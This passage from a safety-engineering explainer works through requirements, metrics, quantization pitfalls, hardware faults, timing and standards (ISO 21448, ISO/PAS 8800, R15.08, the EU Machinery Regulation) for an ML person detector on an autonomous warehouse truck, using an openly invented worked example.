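A triggering condition can also involve how someone moves. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A detector in a warehouse could ignore a worker on a kick scooter for the same reason.

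Conventional risk ratings can hide such conditions. For cars, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Many combinations of these ratings require no safety integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies the ratings to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, it offers the feature where it is unsafe. This event could cause severe injuries, but it received no integrity requirement because exposure is low and the driver can normally intervene.

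The SOTIF screening ignores exposure and depends only on whether someone could be hurt and whether control could be difficult, so it flagged the same event for further assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, constructed the case to make this point. It proves that the conventional rating can miss a hazard, but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

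### From tolerable risk to a miss probability

Machinery assessments often score risks with points. In a risk table in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025), a robot that cannot stop gets an index of 3, while obstacles on the ground get 6. Both hazards have the same severity, but the assessors scored the robot lower for frequency and difficulty of avoidance. The robot's entry mentions workers' feet close to it, yet lists only overheating and explosion as possible damage. Such scores help a team decide what to fix first, but the team cannot use them to derive how often a detector may miss a person.

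The team needs to judge what rate of harm is tolerable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests deriving this rate from the performance of an existing system, from published standards, or from the views of experts and users who know the setting. The principles that Abbaspour and colleagues list for ISO 21448 include that a new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, and that risk should be reduced as low as is reasonably practicable. A warehouse might start with the injury record of its human-driven forklifts.

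A low injury rate can make the choice look easier than it is. At one serious injury per million operating hours, a truck running day and night would seriously injure someone about every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would do so about every six weeks.

Once the team has fixed the tolerable rate, the rest is arithmetic. The number of serious injuries per hour equals the crossings per hour, times the miss probability per crossing, times the chance that a failure to stop causes a serious injury:

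10⁻⁶ = 2 × miss probability × 0.01

miss probability = 10⁻⁶ / (2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The truck may therefore miss a person on no more than one crossing in 20,000. A detector that finds 99.9 per cent of people misses one in 1,000. It would cause 2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, or one every 50,000 hours, which is twenty times the permitted rate.

This target is loose by the usual measures of functional safety. At two crossings per hour, a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per crossing gives 10⁻⁴ failures to stop per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1. The target can be this loose only because 99 in 100 of the truck's failures to stop end without serious injury, for instance because the person steps aside.

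Both estimates in the calculation can go out of date. If a new packing station raises the number of crossings from 2 to 20 per hour, the allowance shrinks to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Workers may also pay less attention to the truck after months of seeing it stop, and then more than one failure in 100 would cause a serious injury. The requirement should state both figures as assumptions that someone at the site has to check.

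As in the pressure vessel example, this allowance has to cover the camera, the computer and the brakes as well as the network. The laser scanner can make the requirement on the network less strict, provided the two don't fail together.

### What the user needs and how the system will behave

IET divides a specification into what the user needs and how the system will behave. Ideally the two are equivalent. The truck's user needs pallets moved without a driver and the risk of injury kept within the tolerable rate, whatever technology the designers choose. The truck's behaviour depends on the technology. For example, it might brake whenever the network's confidence that a person is in the path exceeds a threshold.

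Even a well-written safety function is only a proxy for what people intend. IET's example, "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", seems unambiguous, but it doesn't match what people intend when the signal breaks down or a police officer waves the traffic through. Similarly, if the truck must stop for anyone in its path, it could block the emergency exit when the fire alarm sounds and people stream past.

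IET advises teams to base the requirements on the hazards and possible accidents, then use the requirements to decide what data to collect. It advises against writing the requirements around data the team already has, which can be tempting because data are expensive and often scarce. Suppose the truck's maker owns a large collection of images of upright workers on the day shift. A requirement to detect upright workers in good light would be easy to meet, but it would not protect a picker crouching in a dim aisle at night.

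In practice, it is harder to settle the requirements before considering the technology. IET says that writers of high-level requirements may need to consider the intended technology to avoid specifying the wrong thing. Kurzidem and colleagues consider a complete specification at the outset infeasible, and they expect to renegotiate a requirement if no available measure can meet it. That is reasonable if it leads to a slower truck or a smaller operational design domain (ODD). It is not reasonable if the team raises the tolerable injury rate to suit the model, because the requirement is then derived from the data.

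### Why "detect all pedestrians" resists specification

A requirement to detect all pedestrians is too vague for a tester to decide what counts as a pass. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out a picker who is kneeling. The white paper suggests that "person" would better reflect the intention, but it is still unclear whether a hand reaching out from behind a rack counts as a person. More definitions would help, but they could not cover every combination of pose, clothing, lighting and obstruction, and engineers who could write rules for all of those would have much less need for a learned model.

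Training data fill the gap, but engineers then have no individual statements to which they can trace what the model does, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 points out. They also find it hard to check each safety measure separately, as they usually can in conventional software. For example, adding images of crouching pickers to reduce one risk may change how the network responds to people carrying boxes.

Engineers specify perception as detection tasks they can measure. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the specification list what the system has to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose and movement, and what may interfere, such as poor light, occlusion or unusual clothing. The specification should also give a detection range for each scenario and limits on uncertainty and timing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety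 case for an experimental pedestrian braking system, requires the network to identify a pedestrian whenever the radar calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away.

SMIRK's network also has to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This reduces needless braking, but a worker in a fire-protection suit may not resemble the training data either. The requirements to find people and to ignore unfamiliar inputs can conflict, so the team has to test them together.

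Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives a requirement for image recognition from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The vehicle analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins divides this by the number of signs expected over that distance to get a permissible probability of missing each sign. After considering the frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance, Hawkins requires stop signs to be detected correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. The example does not state the permissible number per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check whether 95 per cent is enough.

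For the truck, a first draft might read: "The system shall detect any adult who stands, walks or crouches in the truck's path and is at least half visible, early enough for the truck to stop, with a miss probability of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵ per crossing." This is specific enough to test. It excludes people who are less than half visible, but people will still step out from behind racks. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the engineers of the surrounding system if the AI system meets its requirements for only part of its inputs. The truck's designers could then make it slow down at blind corners or put up a barrier.

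#### Requirements for the data

Because the data partly specify how the system should behave, they need requirements of their own. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls for enough varied data for each risk in the hazard analysis, and for results that remain stable across variations that a person would regard as the same case. For the crouching picker, this means collecting images from different aisles, distances and angles, with different clothes and loads, and checking that the system still detects the picker after a small change in brightness.

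Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, and asks for samples of every viable combination, of which there could be up to 1,728. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of about 30 images per combination, or less than one for each kind of sign. Heavy rain was underrepresented, and Hawkins describes filling the gap with synthetic images. A team with a limited budget has to prioritise some combinations, and it can use the hazard analysis to decide which.

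The labels also need rules. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) reports unclear class definitions, missing attributes and wrongly drawn bounding boxes as recurring problems. If the specification doesn't define whether a hand behind a rack counts as a person, annotators may label it differently and make the training data inconsistent.

### From images to crossings

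The truck's target is set per crossing, but developers usually measure a detector image by image. Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector gets right, is especially misleading. If each crossing lasts five seconds, someone is in the truck's path for only ten seconds per hour, so a detector that never reports anyone would be right on 99.7 per cent of the images. The miss rate on images that contain people is more informative, but it is not the miss probability per crossing.

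Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, connects the two measures for a camera that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The network processes 12 images in the available time, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. A failure therefore takes seven or more misses. If *p* is the miss probability per image and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

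P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

The result meets the target if *p* is at most about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can be good enough.

As with the reflection on the pressure dial, successive images of one scene are not independent, which Pai acknowledges. Comparing two possible detectors for the truck shows how much this matters. Each misses people in 10 per cent of images, and the truck is assumed to use the same six-out-of-twelve rule. With *p* = 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which happens to be the truck's allowance.

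| | Misses fall at random | The detector misses one person in ten in every image and always finds the others |
|---|---|---|
| Images missed | 10% | 10% |
| Crossings missed | 0.005% | 10% |
| Serious injuries per million operating hours | 1 | 2,000 |

The second detector could be one that never recognises a crouching picker. Pai defends assuming independence when setting requirements, but says engineers must not rely on that assumption when checking whether the system meets them. This works if the limit per taxi operation still applies alongside the limit per image. A team that checked only the limit per image would accept both detectors in the table.

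Kurzidem and colleagues had the same problem with their robot arm. On a deliberately difficult test set, their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked people, or about 25 per cent. They calculated that nine independent misses in a row had a probability below 10⁻⁵, the limit they took from machinery standards. They warn that this holds only if the images are independent and there are no systematic errors, and a person tying a shoe will probably stay bent down longer than nine frames.

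The units don't match either. The limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, while the calculation gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per group of nine images. Even with perfect independence, the detector would meet the limit only if people approached the arm no more than about twice an hour.

The order of the misses matters as well as their number. In the set-up of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered over 1,000 images might do no harm, but fourteen in a row would cause a collision. The detection rate is 98.6 per cent in both cases. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids this problem by treating consecutive hazardous frames as one episode and counting how many episodes a warning system catches.

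Researchers also disagree about whether to combine different errors in one score. Hawkins turns the stop-sign requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. Kurzidem and colleagues consider this score unsuitable for safety because it can hide dangerous errors. They seem to be right about the truck, because a developer could raise the score by removing false alarms about coats while the detector still missed just as many pickers.

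Missing some objects is also much worse than missing others. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms. Its precision was 100 per cent and its recall, the share of objects found, was 56 per cent. The detector scores zero on the paper's metric because one of the missed objects was a cyclist who would probably have died in a collision.

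A single requirement can mix incompatible measures. Abbaspour and colleagues require their road-recognition software to be at least 99 per cent accurate and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also require five outputs per second, which amounts to 180,000 outputs in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 of those to be false. The two limits could be compatible if a long run of errors counts as one false classification, but the requirement would have to state that. The truck's requirement likewise has to define when a crossing begins and ends, and how late a detection can be before it counts as a miss.

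## Building the system: sensors, computers, software and timing

A network that meets its requirements on a developer's workstation still has to run in the truck, with a different camera, different code and a smaller processor. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* divides the work into two V-shaped cycles that form a W. In the first V, engineers design, train and test the model on development computers. The accepted model then serves as the design specification for the second V, in which they implement it on the target hardware. On this view, a product whose outputs differ from the accepted model's contains an implementation error, even if it scores just as well on average.

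### The camera

The choice of camera determines how many pixels a person covers and how noisy the picture is in a dim aisle. Both matter more once developers have compressed the network to fit a small processor. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) found that, in aerial images, the simplest form of compression lost the most accuracy on small objects. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) added artificial noise to test images. At a medium noise level, a small compressed detector lost more than 60 per cent of its accuracy, while a large uncompressed one lost about 27 per cent. The detectors differ in size as well as compression, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, but it is a good reason to test the compressed network on noisy pictures from the actual camera.

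A frozen camera is more dangerous than a dead one because it is harder to notice. If it keeps sending its last picture of an empty aisle, the network will correctly detect nobody in it, even if someone has since entered the aisle. To prevent this, the camera usually puts a counter and a timestamp in every frame, so that the truck can brake when the counter stops or the frame is too old. A mark on the truck's bumper, visible at the edge of the picture, can reveal a covered lens or a camera knocked out of position.

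Simple checks like these are better suited to catching stuck sensors than statistical checks are. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) fed faulty current and voltage readings to a network that estimates the position of an electric motor. None of the four detectors of unfamiliar input they tried picked up missing or stuck readings. They accept this because the network tolerated those faults. But the faults affected only about 1 per cent of the data and lasted at most eight time steps, whereas a camera can stay frozen for minutes.

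Engineers can test the truck's reactions on a bench by connecting its computer to a simulated warehouse. *FaultGene* (2026) does this for driving systems, delaying camera frames, shifting the assumed positions of sensors and flipping bits in the processors. In *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), detectors mostly kept 88 to 99 per cent of their normal detections despite injected faults, which the paper describes as robust. The pass mark for the truck may need to be stricter, because the truck is allowed to miss only one crossing in 20,000. Losing 1 per cent of detections could far exceed that limit if the losses fall within the same crossings.

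### The code between the camera and the network

Training code usually reads finished image files, but the truck's code has to take raw camera data, correct the colours, resize the picture and rescale the pixel values before the network can use them. If any of these steps differs even slightly from how the training images were prepared, the network's output can change.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the resizing method, using the same ultrasound images and trained models. Padding the images to preserve their proportions gave a mean error of 16.59 mm. Squeezing them to fit gave a mean error of 49.45 mm, and the models underestimated the size of every head. Differences between devices can have a similar effect. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 to 17 per cent of images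 were classified differently on at least one type of mobile device, partly because of file compression and image processing.

A team can avoid the problem by training on input prepared by the product's own code. In *Moving Like a Human*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) passed every synthetic training clip for a drone's person detector through the code that runs on the drone. A team with an existing model can instead save raw frames from the truck's camera, run them through both the training code and the product's code, and compare the numbers that reach the network. This comparison needs no labels and quickly exposes swapped colour channels or a wrong scale. The team should repeat it after converting the model, because conversion tools may rearrange the data layout and break code that worked before, as *AIPC* (2026) warns.

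### Compression and conversion

A trained network usually stores its parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Developers often convert them to 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space but have only 256 possible values. The conversion tool runs a few hundred calibration images through the network to find the range of numbers in each part, then chooses a step size that lets the 256 values cover that range.

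Converting a network to 8-bit numbers can make it fail even when the conversion tool works as intended. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of a cucumber-measuring system, the fully converted detector was the fastest version on a Raspberry Pi but detected nothing in any image. The network's output contained both box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1, and the tool used the same step size, 7.71, for all of them. A confidence of 0.85 is about a ninth of a step, so it rounded to zero. Better calibration images could not have helped, because covering 640 with 255 steps requires a step size of at least 2.5, which still rounds 0.85 to zero. Leaving the last part of the network in 32-bit form restored the detections but reduced the speed-up from 2.43 times to 1.37 times. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports another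 8-bit detector whose class scores were all zero, without establishing why.

A single test picture with a person in it would expose a detector like that. Smaller changes are harder to find because average accuracy can stay almost the same. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four common tools and compared every decision with the original's. None of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed any decision. One 8-bit version of an image classifier changed 4.07 per cent of decisions on 7,854 images, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. If converting the truck's network had the same effect, the new errors could all involve crouching pickers.

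In the converted versions that kept their accuracy, most of the decisions that changed were ones where the original model had only slightly preferred one answer to another. Before conversion, Rane therefore chose the 200 training images on which the original model's preference was weakest, then compared the original and converted models' decisions on them. This probe set flagged all 40 converted image models that changed at least 0.5 per cent of decisions, and none of the exact conversions. For the truck, engineers could use the pictures of people with confidence scores nearest the detection threshold. They would still have to rerun the full test set, because 200 pictures are far too few to confirm a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

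The calibration images and the processor also affect the result. Two of Rane's conversions used the same tool but different calibration images, and they disagreed on 3.44 per cent of decisions. Jafari and colleagues found that one method of estimating the ranges cut their detector's accuracy score from 0.694 to 0.361 without any error message. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit file on several processors. Decisions agreed on all 1,000 images when two processors used the same integer routines, and on 958 to 965 when they used different ones. A Qualcomm accelerator did not use the step sizes in the file, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 even though the model compiled and ran normally. An 8-bit model that passed on a workstation therefore needs testing again on the truck's own type of processor.

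For a network that outputs a number, engineers can set one error budget for the whole conversion. Scholz and colleagues use this rule:

import error + 8-bit or similar rounding error + optimisation error + code-generation error ≤ allowed error

The team allowed an error of one degree in motor position, which corresponds to about 0.017 in the network's sine and cosine outputs. More than 95 per cent of the measured errors were within 0.005. This is encouraging but gives little information about the remaining outputs. The team also assumed that code generation was correct and did not measure its error.

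### Faults in memory and arithmetic

A correctly converted network can still give wrong answers if the hardware fails. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and a worn transistor can corrupt the same calculation every time. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to temporary bit errors. Experiments support this reasonably well, provided the errors are temporary.

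Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (*Safe-NEureka*, 2026) simulated faults in a satellite AI accelerator, a chip designed for the repetitive arithmetic in neural networks. For each scenario, they ran a single network layer 100,000 times and injected one fault per run at a random place and time. Each fault either flipped a stored bit or disturbed a signal for one clock cycle. In the unprotected design, 6.5 to 7.6 per cent of the faults left a wrong result in memory. Even fewer would make a detector miss someone, because a wrong number in one layer doesn't necessarily change the network's final answer. A single bad frame also rarely matters to a truck that combines several frames.

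A persistent fault is much more serious. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed a proton beam at a small computer running an image classifier. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the test pictures showed a bird. The program kept producing answers at the normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The 39 answers took about 0.9 seconds, during which the truck would travel 1.8 metres. A scheduled reload then ended the sequence, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted. The beam was far more intense than anything in a warehouse, so the experiment provides no failure rate for the truck, but it shows that a program can appear to run normally while every answer is wrong.

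A calculation with invented figures shows why the duration matters. Suppose that once in 10,000 operating hours, a fault stops the network from detecting anyone until the truck reloads its parameters at the start of the next eight-hour shift. The fault lasts four hours on average, so the network detects nobody for 4 hours in every 10,000. This adds 4 × 10⁻⁴ to its miss probability per crossing, which is eight times the truck's whole allowance, before counting ordinary misses or help from the laser scanner.

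The truck can shorten such faults by regularly running a stored picture of a crouching picker through the network and braking if the answer differs from the recorded one. At one test per minute, the average fault would last 30 seconds and add only about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The test detects only faults that change the network's answer for the stored picture, so designers usually add a checksum over the parameters in memory. A one-minute interval would be much too long for some other systems. According to *PEEK* (2026), car and aircraft standards require a system to finish responding to a hardware fault within a set time, typically milliseconds.

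In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues injected permanent faults into a model of a data-centre graphics processor, using three million simulator hours. About half of the corrupted values became zero. Only 1 per cent became infinity or "not a number", the two values that software often checks for. The simulated processor ran small test programs, so the proportions could differ on a truck's chip running a person detector. Zeros would be a particular problem there, because a confidence score of zero normally means that nobody is present.

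### Why running two processors in step is costly

Conventional safety computers often use lockstep, in which two processors run the same program and a comparator checks that their outputs match in every clock cycle. *PEEK* says lockstep is common in small processors but prohibitively expensive in large ones. An AI accelerator consists largely of arithmetic units working in parallel, so duplicating it completely would roughly double its size and power consumption. *Functional Safety Whitepaper* (Boorom, 2026) calls lockstep impractical for such chips and recommends duplicating selected parts, monitoring results statistically and reducing performance gradually after a fault. Boorom was writing for Siemens, which sells services for designing these alternatives, but cost figures from other designs support the claim that lockstep is impractical for these chips.

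Tedeschi and colleagues divide the existing arithmetic units into two halves, which avoids adding a second set. The halves can share the work or, in a protected mode, both perform the same calculation and repeat it if their results differ. The controller is small, so the design includes three copies of it that vote. In protected mode, the share of faults that left a wrong result fell to between 0.20 and 0.25 per cent. The chip grew by only 15 per cent, but throughput fell by 48 per cent and energy efficiency by 53 per cent. A small network that decides whether a picture contains a person took 5.22 milliseconds instead of 2.89.

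*RedMulE-FT* (2025) combines duplication with error-detecting codes in a chip for matrix multiplication. Full protection added 25.2 per cent to the area, and one million injected faults caused no functional errors. This result implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three in a million faults of the simulated kinds cause functional errors.

Another option is to build checksums into the arithmetic, which *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) describes as cheaper than duplicating hardware. Suppose one layer has two outputs, with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4). The designer adds a third row containing the column sums, (4, 6). For the input (5, 1), the outputs are 7 and 19, and the extra row gives 26, which equals their sum. If a fault turns the 19 into 0, the outputs sum to 7, which does not match 26. However, if a fault sets all three results to zero, they match and the check misses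 the fault. Given how often Tung and colleagues found zeros, a checksum should not be the only protection.

None of these measures corrects a network that misclassifies a crouching picker as a box, so the truck still needs a separate way to stop.

### Reaction time and stopping distance

Several of these changes also make the truck react later. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it needs to brake:

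stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The truck travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its designers assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, but the finished system takes 0.5 seconds. The whole example, including these figures, is invented.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s, as designed | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 1.93 m |
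| 0.5 s, as built | 1.00 m | 1.33 m | 2.33 m |

The extra 0.2 seconds add 0.4 metres to the stopping distance. If a picker steps out 2 metres ahead, the truck as designed stops 7 centimetres short, but the truck as built reaches the picker at 1 m/s, half its original speed. To stop within the original 1.93 metres, the truck as built could travel no faster than about 1.77 m/s.

Such a delay can easily arise from the rule for confirming a person in six out of twelve images. At 60 images per second, twelve images take 0.2 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds for everything else. If the truck's computer can process only 30 images per second, the twelve images take 0.4 seconds and the total rises to 0.5 seconds. Switching on the protected mode of a chip like the one by Tedeschi and colleagues could slow processing by nearly that much. Compressing the model to make it faster could also slow it by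 a similar amount on some processors. Shin found that the same 8-bit model ran 2.11 times faster than the 32-bit version on one processor and 1.76 times slower on another, which lacked a suitable instruction.

An accuracy test won't reveal that a system has slowed down. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, switching the more powerful board to a lower power mode made each cucumber take 2.44 times as long to measure, but the measurements were identical.

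The team also needs to know the worst-case time, not just the average, because a person may step out during the slowest cycle. Thales lists worst-case execution time among the properties to measure on the target, along with latency, memory use and power consumption. For the truck, the team should time the whole chain, from light reaching the camera to the brakes taking hold, with every other program running and several people in view. The team should also test the computer at high temperatures, since many processors slow down when they overheat. The Raspberry Pi in the cucumber study kept its full speed for 30 minutes and peaked at 53 °C, but the laboratory was at 21 °C. A sealed box beside a loading dock in August could be much hotter. A simple timer outside the AI computer should stop the truck whenever a fresh result does not arrive on time.

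### Libraries, records and the installed model

Most of the software that runs the network comes from other companies or open-source projects, and its default settings can change the results. In Rane's study, one tool's default 32-bit setting allowed less precise arithmetic, which changed nine of one model's decisions. Rane also encountered five defects while following the tools' instructions. In two cases, the conversion finished but the model then failed to load. One tool's 8-bit output was also a hazard, though not a defect, because a program that didn't apply the scale could mistake the output codes for ordinary scores.

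Before delivery, the team should fix the version of every library, keep a copy of each, compare downloads with the suppliers' published fingerprints and check for known defects. If a library's version changes, even just to correct a security flaw, the team needs to repeat the tests on the target. ISO/IEC warn that when a network is trained on rented computers, an attacker could alter the data so that the network passes normal tests and fails only in situations the attacker has chosen. They suggest removing little-used parts of the network and retraining it lightly on data that the team has kept protected. This reduces the danger but can't prove that nobody tampered with the model.

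Engineers identify files by their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one bit does. Conversion rewrites the model file, so the installed model has a different hash from the accepted one. An assessor therefore needs records that connect the two files.

| Record | What it contains | What an assessor can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources and hashes of the training, calibration and test images, and who could change them | No test image was also a training image |
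| Accepted model | Hash of the trained model, with its training code and settings | Which model passed the acceptance tests |
| Conversion | Tool versions, settings, calibration images and hash of the converted file | The converted file came from the accepted model |
| Parameters | Detection threshold, confirmation rule, image size and speed limit | The truck uses the tested settings |
| Target tests | Hash of the converted file, processor type, library versions, power mode and results | The tests used the same file and type of computer as the product |
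| Delivered truck | Hashes read back from its memory, and its answers on the probe images | The truck contains the tested model and settings |

Parameters such as the detection threshold need their own record because they are often stored outside the model file. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would make the truck fail to detect many people, but the model's hash would not change. ISO/IEC call for similar control of data, including its origin, quality and access rights, throughout the model's life.

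The assessor can pick a finished truck, read the hashes from its memory and follow the records back to the accepted model. Matching hashes are strong evidence, but some software optimises a model again each time it loads, so the same file may not produce the same calculations. The last record therefore includes the model's answers on the probe images. With the same processor type and library versions, those answers should match the target test report on every image. Even one difference is a reason to hold the truck back until the team has explained it.

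## Handing over, installing and commissioning the system on site

Matching hashes confirm that a finished truck contains the tested model, but they do not cover conditions at the warehouse it is going to. The aisles there may be darker than in the test images, and a technician may mount the camera at a slightly different angle.

No single organisation has all the relevant knowledge at this stage. The manufacturer knows how the model behaves, and the user knows how people behave in the warehouse. The integrator (the party that combines supplied equipment into a working installation at a site) has to bring that knowledge together. IET wants the responsibilities of owners and users to be clear, and considers it critical that people use a system only in the environments and contexts for which it was validated.

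### Manufacturer, integrator and user

ANSI/A3 R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, has one part for each of these parties. Before Part 2 appeared, integrators of mobile robots had only general safety requirements for industrial machinery, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). The Association for Advancing Automation published Part 3, for users, on 23 April 2026 (A3, 2026).

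| Part | Written for | Year | Surroundings it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | 2020, reaffirmed in 2026 | Specified operating environment: the conditions the manufacturer documents |
| 2 | Integrator | 2023 | Deployed operating environment: the site where the integrator installs the robots |
| 3 | User | 2026 | Current operating environment: the site as it is now |

The third term matters because warehouses change. A site that matched the manufacturer's conditions at installation may have new racks and a glass door a year later. Part 3 therefore emphasises managing changes to the surroundings as well as to the robots, according to a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

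Pratt (2022), in *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, explains that the surroundings get so much attention because a mobile robot can drive up to someone who has no intention of dealing with it. Workers are in danger from a fixed robot only if they walk up to it, which they usually do on purpose and after some training. With a mobile robot, the entire building becomes the "cell", the area that a fence would otherwise enclose. Pratt was interim chair of the R15.08 committee and quoted clauses from a draft of Part 2, so the published wording may differ.

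In that draft, the integrator must carry out a risk assessment and should ask the user to take part. The integrator must follow all the manufacturer's specifications and reduce any risk that the integration itself adds. The integrator may add limits to the manufacturer's operating environment, but the draft clause does not mention removing any. If the manufacturer of a truck excludes wet floors, an integrator who wants to run the truck through a wet loading bay has to go back to the manufacturer.

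Under Pratt's definitions, R15.08 covers a vehicle that plots its own course in an industrial building. A vehicle that follows a fixed path comes under other standards unless it carries a robot arm. The warehouse truck in the invented example steers around obstacles, so it would probably fall under R15.08.

ANSI describes Part 1 as intended mainly for workplaces where the people who interact with the robots have had safety training. The lorry drivers who walk in from the loading dock have had none. Someone has to keep them out of the aisles or brief them at the door, and the standard's division of duties helps only if a named person accepts that job. Duties are most likely to be missed when a warehouse buys a truck and sets it up with its own staff, because the company may not realise that it is then the integrator as well as the user.

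### What the manufacturer hands over

Manufacturers, integrators and users pass on their knowledge through what R15.08 calls "information for use". This table gives an invented example for the truck.

| Item | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Indoor aisles with a dry, level floor and the lights on; up to 2 m/s; adults who stand, walk or crouch |
| Assumptions about the site | Two people cross the path per operating hour; one failure to stop in 100 causes serious injury |
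| Known limitations | May miss people who are less than half visible, who run, or who wear full fire-protection suits |
| Mounting tolerances | Camera 2 m above the floor, within 2 cm; pitch within 0.2° of the set angle |
| Load and braking | Stops within 2.33 m at full speed with the rated load on a dry floor |
| Required maintenance | Clean the lens every shift; check the camera angle every month and after any collision |
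| Remaining risks | Someone who steps out less than 2.33 m ahead may be hit; a load may slide during hard braking |

The second row is a condition of use, just like the dry floor, but sites often overlook it because it reads like background to the manufacturer's calculation.

Limitations are useful only if someone on site can recognise when they apply. A shift manager can act on a minimum light-meter reading, but not on a warning that "performance may degrade in poor light". The R15.08 draft calls for information that suits the reader's education and technical understanding, but it also allows the integrator's handbook to include the manufacturers' information merely by reference. A cleaner is unlikely to look up an appendix in the camera supplier's manual, so the integrator should copy any limitation that affects people on the floor into the site's own instructions.

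### EU law on machinery that contains AI

Machinery manufacturers in the European Union still work under a directive from 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the directive still applies to a machine that a manufacturer places on the market on 19 January 2027 or earlier. An identical machine that reaches the market a day later has to meet the Regulation instead.

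The Regulation counts software as a safety component if it performs a safety function and its supplier sells it separately. A company that sells only the truck's person detector could therefore have a manufacturer's duties. The definitions cover manufacturers, importers and distributors but not integrators. However, machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole count as a single piece of machinery. An integrator who links trucks, conveyors and a fleet computer in this way may become the legal manufacturer of the combination, and so may a warehouse that builds one for its own use.

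The Regulation requires an outside body to take part in assessing certain categories of machinery before sale, and two of these categories concern machine learning that performs safety functions. Both refer to "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that IBF Solutions also quotes from the Regulation's requirements for control systems. The phrase clearly covers a system that continues to learn in use. It is less clear whether it covers the truck, whose network stays fixed after training, so the manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body well before delivery. In a *Joint industry position*, industry associations asked for at least two more years before these assessment rules apply, but the amendments adopted in 2026 did not include that delay.

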